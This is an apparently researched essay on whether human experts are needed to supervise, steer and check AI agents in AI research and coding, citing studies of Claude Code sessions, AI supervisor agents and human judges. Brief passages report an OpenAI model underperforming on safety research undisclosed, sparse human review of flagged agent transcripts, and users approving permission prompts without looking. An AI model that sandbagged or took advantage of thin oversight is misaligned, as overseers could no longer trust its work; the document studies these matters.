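Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

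This result doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because every one of the 129 moments came just before a researcher made a poor choice. Claude could often suggest a better step at those moments and still do worse over a whole project. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to trouble, but nobody had carried out Claude's suggestion, so any problems with it were unknown.

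Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments, at which the researcher's next step had been a strong one. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do in an ordinary session. If researchers choose badly at a share *p* of moments and well at the rest, the judge would prefer Claude's step in

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.44*p*

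of all cases. If researchers go wrong 30% of the time, this comes to about 33%. Claude would win more than half of the comparisons only if researchers went wrong at more than 68% of moments, which seems unlikely for people who do this for a living.

This calculation is crude because many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% describes the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone. The judge also knew the outcome, which probably made the 64% too high and the 20% too low. Anthropic says the 129 moments are not a like-for-like comparison. They are more useful for comparing models with each other, because every model faced the same moments. On that measure, Claude improved noticeably in about five months.

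The results suggest that Claude is useful as a second opinion. Its advice could help a researcher avoid some detours, but always following it would mean giving up many good steps. To benefit, the researcher has to judge whether Claude's suggestion is better than their own before trying either. Recognising a good idea may be easier than having one, but it takes much the same knowledge.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude leads

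Anthropic later estimated, from a wider sample, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how people and AI had divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level below "leads", where AI does large parts under close direction.

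People have also handed over much of the monitoring to software. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for a further check, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, which is a different task from judging whether an experiment was well designed. But it shows that a company can describe its agents as supervised when people read only a very small part of their work.

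Research as a whole has sped up much less than coding. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Yet in August the company did not believe that AI had even doubled the pace of its AI research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR thought AI assistance explained most of the increase, The Rundown AI reports.

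Those figures could mean that people's decisions are the slowest part of the process, or that researchers have to wait for computing power. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### One researcher and a new model

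The start-up Mirendil is a simpler case, because a single person directed the agents. In October 2026, the company announced that one researcher had built a language model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months. Computing for the whole project, including small experiments and the final training run, cost less than $10 million. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), agents wrote more than 99% of the code and helped run the experiments and fix problems. The researcher decided which ideas to try and judged how well they had worked.

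The model did well on the measure Mirendil chose, which covers only how well a model predicts the next piece of code. On code from seven projects published after its training, it averaged 0.222 bits per byte. That was better than three well-known open models, which scored between 0.242 and 0.247, and worse than Kimi-K3, which scored 0.193. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kimi-K3 and one of the other models because they had already been through post-training, which can make a model worse at plain prediction.

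Mirendil's project is convincing evidence that training a competitive model no longer takes a large team of engineers, but weaker evidence that the one remaining researcher was necessary. Nobody repeated the project with an agent choosing the approaches, or with a capable programmer who had never trained a model. Even without proof that an expert improved the project, the company had good reason to keep one, because the expense would have been small compared with computing. If the researcher cost $1 million a year, three and a half months came to about $290,000, or 3% of a $10 million computing bill.

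Mirendil also has a reason to emphasise how little its staff had to do. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins describes it as a laboratory rebuilt around AI, and one of its founders previously started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research. Its statement that a person still picked the approaches is therefore fairly credible, but the statement is not evidence that an agent would have picked worse ones.

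People also step in on long jobs that a computer can check. In September 2026, agents working for Resolution, a research organisation, spent a week translating a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. The job produced about 600,000 lines and cost an estimated $135,000. A researcher intervened at about thirty points, or roughly four times a day, and the code needed substantial reorganising afterwards. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't be used to check whether the definitions express what the mathematician meant or whether the agents have chosen a sensible route. Both checks may need someone who knows the theorem, though several of the interventions may only have saved time.

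### Why people still do the planning

One explanation for all these cases is that agents plan badly. In the shadow evaluations, agents did competent engineering but tested their ideas poorly and gave up too early. The complaints from OpenAI's researchers and Claude's low score at moments when the researcher had chosen well also support this explanation. So does METR's visit to Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

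The other explanation is that companies haven't handed planning over yet. Work habits usually change more slowly than AI models. At OpenAI in August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent computing a day, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Some of that gap must come from differences between jobs, but some probably comes from how willing people are to delegate. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic grew quickly during 2026, and Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the choice of ideas is starting to shift to AI too.

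For choosing research questions and interpreting unclear results, the first explanation has better support, because the shadow evaluations tested agents on those decisions and experts found the work poor. But those agents ran on older models. For routine approvals and many mid-task corrections, there is little evidence either way. The Rundown AI mentions a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. To judge whether the engineer was needed, we would have to know how often engineers refuse such requests and whether the repairs they refuse would have caused harm.

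Companies could test whether human corrections help by copying an agent's job partway through. When a researcher is about to correct an agent, the software could save the state of the job and run two copies, one with the correction and one without. A reviewer who doesn't know which is which would then compare the results. If the uncorrected copies did just as well, researchers were mostly making corrections out of habit. The test would take little compute for a coding task but a great deal for a large training run, so there it could only cover the hours just after the correction.

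Testing whether planning requires an expert would take a longer experiment. A company could have an agent, an expert and a capable person from another field each write a plan for every question in a set of research questions. Agents would carry out all the plans with the same amount of computing, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing who wrote each plan. If the expert's plans led to better results than the agent's but the outsider's did not, the company would need experts for planning, not just capable people. If all three did equally well, it could hand planning over to agents, except for decisions it reserves for people because a person should be responsible for them.

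Existing records would also help show whether agents' ability or researchers' habits limit delegation. If ability is the limit, researchers should hand over more planning soon after a better model arrives, and teams doing similar work should do so at about the same time. If habit is the limit, teams with the same model and similar work should differ widely in how much they delegate, and those that delegate more should get results at least as good. Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because an engineer who approves a thousand repairs and stops one may have prevented a failure serious enough to justify all the time spent on approvals.

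## Whether expert supervisors get better results, and which skills matter

OpenAI's count of interventions includes those by anyone who steps in on an agent's work, whether or not they know the subject. The third premise in the case for expertise was that only someone who knows the domain catches an agent's errors. This can be true only if domain knowledge makes people better supervisors. Usage records and experiments suggest that it does, but less reliably than the premise requires.

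### Success rates in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts in place of researchers and judged who made each decision, how much the user seemed to know about the task, and whether the session succeeded.

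On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The engineer and the agent split the overnight job in much the same way.

The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

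A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as having hit trouble if, for example, a test failed, Claude repeatedly tried the same thing or the user expressed frustration.

| Outcome | Novices | Higher ratings |
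|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. If the figures are right, a supervisor needs a working knowledge of the task, and deep mastery adds only a little. Experts outperform novices by a larger ratio after hitting trouble, which is when a supervisor has most to do. The experts' true advantage may be larger still, because the tasks on which they hit trouble were worth about twice as much on average as those on which novices did, and were probably harder.

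Most of these sessions were much shorter than the jobs a company might leave running for days. A typical session had about four prompts, each triggering around ten actions. Anthropic also excluded sessions in which someone starts the agent with a single command and does not talk to it again. The study is therefore better evidence about supervising an agent through conversation than about checking in on a long run.

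### When one model rates both the user and the result

These figures have a weakness, which is that a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. A failed session could therefore lower the user's expertise rating, even if lack of expertise didn't cause the failure. For example, two users might be equally knowledgeable. In one session, Claude's first attempt works, and the user confirms it and leaves. In the other, Claude gets stuck, the user tries one suggestion after another, and Claude corrects several of them. The second user would look less expert because the rating depends partly on who corrects whom.

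A modest bias of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose 270 of 1,000 sessions are verified successes, and actual novices succeed as often as everyone else. If the model labels the user a novice in 10% of the successes and 20% of the other sessions, the labeled novices have 27 successes and 146 other sessions, a success rate of 16%. The remaining users have a success rate of 29%. These rates nearly match the published figures. The published gap may still be real, but the transcripts alone can't establish that.

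The expertise and success ratings also share some evidence. Asking Claude to verify its work counts as a sign of expertise, and a passing test counts as a sign of success, so a user who asks for tests scores higher on both even if the code is no better. Novices also do worse on the looser measure, at least partial success, which doesn't require a test or a commit, but a model still judges that from the same conversation.

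Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work, the same subject, a similar estimated value, and users from the same broad occupational group (software or other). This accounts for several other explanations, such as that experts might have chosen kinds of work that succeed more often, or used Claude Code more in later months, when the models were better. The controls can't correct a biased rating, because the ratings in every matched group come from the same source. Tasks within each group can also still differ in difficulty. For example, a user who works on a familiar, well-tested codebase will sound like an expert and already have tests for the work to pass. The comparison also doesn't control for experience with Claude Code, so some of the apparent benefit of knowing the subject could come from knowing the tool.

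The company checked its classifiers against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as writing code contained code changes. There is no such record of what a user knew before the session began, and a short survey beforehand would have measured that better.

### A prediction task with nothing to predict

For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with the same agent, and had people grade the results. The group included five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. A survey asked about their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills, and the researchers divided them at a natural gap in the scores into eight experts and twelve novices. The experts were all five data scientists, two product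 managers and one software engineer.

The task came from a test used to hire data scientists. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The dataset included hours spent in meetings and on email but, as noted in the instructions, had no column showing who had left. Each participant had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Job applicants had been given several days, without AI.

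A model can't learn to predict departures without examples of them, so anyone training one had to invent a substitute label. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it included the information that defined the label among the model's inputs, a mistake known as label leakage.

Suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week outside normal hours as having "left", then trains a model to predict that label from the number of those hours.

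| Employee | Hours outside normal time | Invented label | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 12 | Left | Left |
| Chloe | 6 | Stayed | Left |
| Dev | 3 | Stayed | Stayed |

The model can match the invented label for all four employees just by learning the ten-hour rule. It is right about what really happened to only two of them, which is no better than chance. But the dataset doesn't include the last column, so the notebook shows 100% accuracy. Testing the model on new employees doesn't expose the problem, because the same rule produced their labels. Adding some randomness to the label lowers the score, but the model still learns nothing about who leaves.

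A careful participant could keep the columns that define the label out of the inputs, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a label from a later week. Removing only a risk score calculated from several columns doesn't help, because the model can reconstruct the score from those columns. Even the good solutions only make the prototype a fair demonstration of the method. The company would need records of who left to find out whether the prototype predicts real departures.

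### Experts understood more but finished less

Two researchers graded the notebooks with the help of an AI tool, correcting its errors. The completeness score measured whether a notebook contained everything the task asked for. The validity score measured whether the participant had dealt with the missing label, built a reasonable substitute for it, avoided leakage and tested the model properly. Participants also answered questions about what they had built, such as how the label worked and which inputs the model used.

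| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (average) | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding (average) | 51% | 22% |
| Working code from start to finish, with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were also about 15 percentage points more complete on average. The nine-point difference in validity is too small to mean much with so few notebooks. The difference in leakage is just as unreliable, since one more expert notebook with leakage would have reversed it.

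Experts had a clearer advantage in understanding, but their scores varied widely. Three of the eight experts scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 82%. The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the agent. One handed the job to three helper agents, chose not to look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result. No novice scored above 60%, and two designers scored zero on understanding even though they produced complete notebooks.

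None of the eleven people whose models had leakage noticed it. The only two participants who recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it were data scientists. This fits the idea that catching such errors takes domain knowledge, but four experts made the same mistake without noticing, so an expert who doesn't look closely is little better as a safeguard than a novice.

Working methods probably explain some of these differences. Participants who explored the data and broke the task into parts before building anything averaged 65% for validity and 18% for completeness. Those who pasted the instructions into the agent averaged 51% and 82%. Since four of the five people in the first group were experts, the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of working method. Across all participants, those who made more of the decisions themselves understood more of the result but completed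 less of the work.

People were also poor judges of their own supervision. Those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their notebooks, but the graders didn't rate those notebooks any higher. Before the task, seven of the twelve novices described their usual role with agents as more active than the one they took, and none described it as less active. A manager who chooses supervisors by asking how carefully they check an agent's work could easily choose badly.

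The 30-minute limit may have made expertise look less useful than it is. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) followed 36 students on a graduate data-science course, with backgrounds ranging from music to computer science. In exercises of about 15 minutes, the more technically experienced students did better without AI, but there was no significant difference when everyone had an AI assistant. In assignments set every two weeks, technical experience predicted higher grades even though everyone had the assistant. The assistant was much simpler than a current agent, so the size of the effect is out of date. But the same pattern could apply to agents, since an expert needs time to investigate a suspicious result.

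Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. With 20 people from one company, a few unusual sessions can change an average a lot. The experts' high scores for understanding are still better evidence than the transcript ratings, because the survey came before the work, so the outcome could not affect the answers.

### Domain knowledge, coding skill and practice with agents

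A supervisor can know the subject, know how to program, or have experience working with agents. These skills matter separately to anyone choosing a supervisor, but most studies mix them together. Even the survey of the 20 professionals counted frequent use of AI for data science as part of data-science expertise.

Coding skill seems to matter least for ordinary software tasks. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations had verified success, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Across all sessions, the figures were 30% and 26%. This comparison is less open to the objection about transcripts, because the model inferred occupation from clues such as file names, project descriptions and vocabulary, which mostly stay the same when a session goes badly. But people outside software may attempt simpler programs, which would hide part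 of the benefit of coding skill. Managers had the highest rate, which Anthropic suggests may be because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

The distinction is less clear for training runs, where some of the domain knowledge is about code. A person needs to know both what a setting should do and how software can ignore it to suspect that the setting never reached the training program, as happened in Li's dashcam experiments. The study of the students could not separate programming experience from data-science experience either, because students with more of one tended to have more of the other.

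People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one prompt and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

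These two changes fit together because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, while someone who lets Claude run has to interrupt it. Experienced users therefore seem to have replaced approval with monitoring. They may also take on harder tasks, and some of the change may only reflect the default settings, which require approval until the user turns it off. The figures do not show whether the extra interruptions led to better results. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people may be slower to adopt this kind of supervision in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

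In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much practice helps people who already know the subject. They gave 93 freelancers, who had almost ten years' experience on average, tasks from their own occupations. Those more familiar with language models tended to do better, though the correlation was modest (about 0.3). The number of messages they sent made no detectable difference.

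The best quarter of these workers, together with an agent, beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the worst quarter did so in only 27%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Shao and colleagues estimated each worker's skill from the same task scores that they used in the comparisons. A worker who had a lucky session would tend to move into the top group and also win the comparison. This problem also weakens the evidence that a poor supervisor is worse than none.

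In the student study, familiarity with language models did not predict grades. One possible reason is that the freelancers all knew their fields, which made differences in practice easier to see, while the students varied widely in what they knew. Practice may help people apply knowledge they already have, but not make up for knowledge they lack. To test this properly, researchers would need to give the same job to, for instance, statisticians who have never used an agent and heavy agent users who know no statistics.

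Domain knowledge may be most valuable when the data alone don't reveal what matters. Luo, Du and colleagues (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026) ran a ten-day competition with 17 problems from fields such as insurance, healthcare and food production. The 29 teams could use any AI tools. Claude Code, working alone, would have placed tenth. According to Luo and colleagues, people contributed by working out why models failed, using knowledge of the field to choose inputs, and judging which model would work on new data.

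The competition was uneven, though. The agent had ten minutes per problem, while each team had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The organisers had also designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly. But teams scored zero on any problem they skipped, which helped the agent because it attempted them all. The best teams' results show that people using AI can beat an agent with little time on problems that reward domain knowledge, but not how much of the lead came from that knowledge and how much from the extra time.

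### What a good supervisor does

At the start, a supervisor can help most by framing the task, which includes telling the agent things it can't find out for itself. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32%). They could have supplied some of that context in the first prompt. In the employee task, a good prompt would have told the agent that no column shows who left, and that the columns used to create a substitute must not be inputs. Those instructions take a few seconds to write, but only someone who knows about leakage would think of the second one.

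The supervisor also has to set a success criterion that a bad result can't meet. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues asked the agent whether the prototype included all the requirements. The notebook was complete, but the designer missed the leakage, because checking that every required part is present doesn't test whether the parts make sense. A stronger requirement would be for the model to predict departures in next quarter's personnel records better than a simple guess. The agent couldn't have met that requirement with the available data, and it could have reported that instead of an accuracy of 100%.

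Splitting the work makes mistakes easier to find before other work depends on them. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole job will be right only about 60% of the time. A skilled supervisor knows which step the others depend on and checks that one most carefully. In the employee task, it would have been enough to have the agent stop for review after defining the label and listing the inputs. A mistake in those few lines is much easier to find than the same mistake in a finished notebook.

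Experts sometimes delegate large pieces of work and sometimes direct the agent closely. In the Claude Code sessions, an expert's prompt led to about twelve actions and a novice's to about five. In the employee task, however, most of the people who directed the agent closely were experts. Familiarity probably explains the difference. One data scientist said that in their daily job they mostly read summaries of an agent's work, but that they would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. A supervisor can delegate larger pieces when they have a good idea of what the result should look like.

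That expectation also helps them notice implausible results. Nobody can predict with near-perfect accuracy which employees will resign, so a score above 90% should raise suspicion even before anyone reads the code. But knowledge is not much use unless supervisors habitually compare claims with evidence. In a separate exercise without AI, the same 20 professionals reviewed an analysis of who was using a software product, in which the researchers had planted eight flaws. Fourteen noticed that it excluded everyone who didn't use the product. No one pointed out that the correlations were almost exactly zero and that the written conclusions omitted this. Writing down a plausible range before a job finishes would give the supervisor something to compare with the result.

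Finally, a supervisor has to know when to stop a run. About 17% of the interruptions of Claude Code happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the employee task, one expert and one novice started helper agents that took longer than they expected, and neither finished in time. If a run has ten hours left at $50 an hour, finishing it costs $500. If a good result would be worth $2,000, continuing makes sense only when the chance of getting one is above 25%. Estimating that chance takes experience with similar runs.

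There is less evidence for this skill than for the others, because few of the sessions lasted long enough to need it. In early 2026, only about one in a thousand Claude Code turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Stopping too soon can also be a mistake, as it would have been with the best weight-decay schedule in the Muon experiments.

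## Checking the result, and whether AI can do the checking

Someone has to decide whether to accept an agent's output, even if a supervisor watched the run closely. That decision needs an expert only if an automatic test, a second AI and an ordinary reader would all miss the errors.

### What makes a result easy or hard to check

An agent may spend an hour writing a program that sorts a million names. Checking the output takes seconds, because a short test can confirm that the names are in order and that none is missing. Whoever writes the test doesn't need to know how the program sorts.

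A test suite can still miss errors in situations that its author didn't think of. Suppose an agent splits one layer of a neural network across several GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of a sum, and the software should combine the parts and then add a constant, called the bias, once. If every GPU instead adds the bias to its own part, the total includes it once per GPU. With a bias of 0.5, the output is correct on one GPU and 1.5 too high on four. A test on a single GPU would pass, so the author has to know enough to test on several.

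Some checks need more computing power than insight. For example, repeating the runs with new random seeds would probably have exposed the inflated results in InnovationEval.

Checking can be as hard as doing the work when the score is flawed. In the employee-prediction task, the notebooks ran without errors, and rerunning them would have given the same high accuracy. To find the label leakage, a checker has to trace how the agent invented the label and compare the columns used to create it with the model's inputs. Building the model properly takes the same reasoning, so checking saves a data scientist a lot of typing but requires about as much knowledge.

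### A second agent that steers the first

An AI supervisor can look for errors while there is still time to correct them. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent does the task and another supervises it. The worker can send a progress note and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The software also alerts the supervisor to errors, long silences and the final result. The supervisor can read the worker's record, send advice for the worker's next turn, or abort the run. The worker's command output stays out of the supervisor's working memory unless the supervisor asks for it, which leaves more room for the goal and recent events.

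Both agents run on the same language model, either GLM-5.1 or Kimi-K2.6. On 89 command-line tasks with GLM-5.1, PILOT succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for Pi, the single-agent program that PILOT extends. With Kimi-K2.6, PILOT succeeded 71.3% of the time and Pi 66.9%.

To find out how much the steering contributed, Xiao and colleagues read the records of the successful runs. They credited the supervisor only if it identified a specific error or dead end, the worker followed its advice, and the corrected approach led to success.

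| Successes credited to steering | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GLM-5.1 | 0% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| With Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 8.1% | 19.7% | 10.6% |

With GLM-5.1, steering accounts for about three of 128 successful runs, which would raise the success rate by less than two percentage points. PILOT's lead over Pi was six points, so most of it must have come from something else, such as the division of work or chance. With Kimi-K2.6, the runs credited to steering would add more than seven points, but PILOT's lead was only 4.4. Some of those runs would probably have succeeded anyway, or the supervisor harmed other runs. Xiao and colleagues credited steering only in successful runs, so they did not count the runs that bad advice spoiled.

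In one of the hard tasks, the worker made the mistake of adding the bias on every GPU, and the supervisor corrected it. In another, which required writing a small program that beats others in a simulated computer, the worker spent over twenty minutes adjusting a design that kept drawing its matches. The supervisor then told it to find a published program and test that against the real opponents, and an adapted version of the published program passed.

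The supervisor and the worker were the same model in these cases, so the supervisor had no knowledge that the worker lacked. It helped by reviewing the work without being immersed in the details. This is evidence against the third premise, at least for errors that a model can recognise when it stops to check.

PILOT's supervisor also writes down lessons for later runs. Over repeated passes through the same 89 tasks, the success rate with GLM-5.1 rose from 66.3% on the first pass to a best of 80.9%. However, the system kept only lessons from runs that had passed the benchmark's own tests, so the supervisor did not decide which lessons to keep. In work without such tests, the system would need another way to tell useful lessons from mistaken ones.

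### Training a model to supervise

A model can also learn to supervise well. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model to supervise another that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Typically, the searching model finds the actress it needs, then mistakenly keeps searching for the film she appeared in.

At each step, the supervisor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to step in. The system compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

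priority = *p*(yes) ÷ (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)).

This takes very little computing. The further the priority is above a chosen threshold, the more likely the system is to start the computing-heavy stage, in which the supervisor reasons about the problem and writes advice. Lowering the threshold makes the supervisor step in more often.

The training works as follows:

1. Take a half-finished search from an earlier run.
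2. Have the supervisor write several different pieces of advice at that point.
3. Finish the search several times with each piece of advice, and several times with none.
4. Reward the advice that led to better answers, and teach the quick judgment to give higher priority to points where advice changed the outcome most.

Suppose the search scores 0.4 on average without advice, and three pieces of advice lead to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The average of all four scores is 0.45, so training reinforces only the first piece. The priority of that point is the average size of the change from the score without advice, (0.3 + 0 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.13. A drop in score raises the priority as much as an equal gain, because the quick judgment is used to identify where stepping in matters, and the second stage is responsible for giving good advice.

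Across seven sets of questions, the searcher averaged 42.7 out of 100 by itself. An untrained supervisor added 1.84 points and a trained one added 6.66, with about one intervention per question. When the same model checked the finished answer instead, it lowered the score by about a point without training and raised it by about two with training. One reason may be that a late check can only send the searcher back to try again.

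When the untrained supervisor oversaw a team of five agents and stepped in on about a quarter of turns, the team's score fell by 1.04 points. When it had to step in every time one agent passed work to another, the score fell by 7.14 points, and the team took 24 turns per question instead of nine. After training, the supervisor raised the team's score by 3.90 points in the first condition and 5.34 points in the second.

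The supervisor was a newer and stronger model than the searcher, so part of these gains may have come from it doing some of the work itself. That would fit the gain of 17.11 points on the single searcher when the supervisor intervened most often. The supervisor also improved three searchers it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the habits of one model. But Shen and colleagues could reward good advice only because every training question had a known answer. There is no known answer to which research direction to pursue, so it is unclear how a model could learn to supervise that choice in the same way.

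### What AI checkers miss

AI checkers do well at catching missing work. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave small agents a fictional patient's records in 98 files and asked for 15 summary documents. A larger model then turned the task into a list of criteria, looked for evidence that the agent had met each one, and sent the agent back to fix any gaps. One audit raised completion from 44% to 78% for an agent with 4 billion parameters. The scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether their contents were right.

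The AI tool that helped grade the employee-prediction notebooks sometimes missed a subtler flaw, leakage. Ma and colleagues gave the tool, which ran on an OpenAI model, a written marking scheme that included leakage. The two expert graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the leakage item.

The 9% error rate is less tolerable than it sounds because the errors were concentrated where they mattered most. The tool scored eight items for each of 20 notebooks, so only 20 of the 160 scores concerned leakage. If most of the 15 corrections were to leakage scores, the tool got at least 8 of those 20 wrong, compared with at most 7 of the other 140. The number of errors may be higher than 15, because the experts saw the tool's score and reasons before giving their own and could have accepted some errors that sounded convincing.

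These corrections are good evidence for the third premise, although the tool was only one model with one set of instructions. Adding more AI checkers would help if they made different mistakes. Three checkers that each miss 30% of errors independently would together miss only 2.7%, but if they all miss the same errors, the extra two catch nothing more. In this study, Anthropic's model tended to build leakage into the notebooks and OpenAI's model sometimes failed to notice it, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will miss different errors.

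An AI checker may also do less than its best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

But agents can sometimes find faults in the measures that people give them. Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data* describes an agent that searched for a better mix of training data for models that handle images and text. The agent ran experiments to challenge the human team's earlier findings and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks. Its best mix scored 62.8%. The team's own mix scored 58.8% and had taken more than 200,000 GPU hours of comparisons and experiments.

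### A score against 300 human judges

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a May 2026 experiment that tested both an agent's score and the value of a brief human intervention. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, used Karpathy's autoresearch loop to improve the preference training of a small language model. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one labelled better, and makes the model more likely to give the better answer relative to the other. The score was the share of held-back pairs for which this relative likelihood had risen. For instance, a pair counted as a success if the better answer became twice as likely and the other only 1.5 times as likely. An untrained model scores 0.5 by definition, because the likelihood of both answers is unchanged.

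The agent worked unattended for about eight hours and had 50 attempts, of which 45 ran. It adjusted learning rates, optimiser settings and versions of the training objective. One run reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it, and its final choice scored 0.492. After its tenth experiment, the agent noted that it should try LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, but it never did.

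A researcher then started a conversation with the same model and asked it to review the 50 experiments and propose something new. Within minutes, Claude suggested LoRA and a filter that kept only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It then wrote the code and ran the training. The researcher spent about five minutes on this.

Prolific had 305 people compare answers from the models without knowing which model had written them. They made 1,507 judgments on 50 everyday prompts.

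| Model | Automatic score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| LoRA and filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| The same with a larger LoRA | 0.648 | 59.7% |

Only the two models from the conversation clearly beat the untrained one. The researcher's prompt contained no knowledge of preference training, and Prolific thinks anyone used to running agents could have written it. A script could send the same prompt every ten experiments, though Prolific didn't test this. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of interrupting an agent than for the value of an expert. It was also a single run, and in another the agent might have found LoRA without help.

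The judges' preferences partly contradicted the score. They ranked the untrained model last, while the score placed it above the first two trained models. They also ranked the smaller LoRA above the larger one overall. Prolific's technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, attributes this to the labels, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4. A model can raise its score by writing the long, heavily structured answers GPT-4 favors, even where people would like something shorter. On prompts that called for an emotional tone, people chose the lower-scoring model in 24 of 40 cases. Asked for a haiku about autumn, the highest-scoring model repeated the same verses over and over, and all three judges preferred a lower-scoring model's poem.

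The evidence for a disagreement at the top is weak, however. When judges compared the two LoRA models directly, they chose the larger one 52.1% of the time, which is no different from chance. Prolific retrained each model for about an hour before showing its answers to people, while the first two models' scores match those from the agent's ten-minute runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the extra training.

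Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits if developers conclude that automatic scores need human judges. Another of its articles, *Post-training an LLM with human data*, mentions a pool of more than 300,000 recently active people. But Prolific published the judgments, so others can check its analysis. Even if its conclusion about the score is right, the people who caught the problem were ordinary readers, not experts in training models. They were suitable judges because the answers were written for ordinary readers.

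### People who approve without looking

People also check poorly when there is too much to check. By default, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are probably harmless, but someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands has little reason to read the next one carefully.

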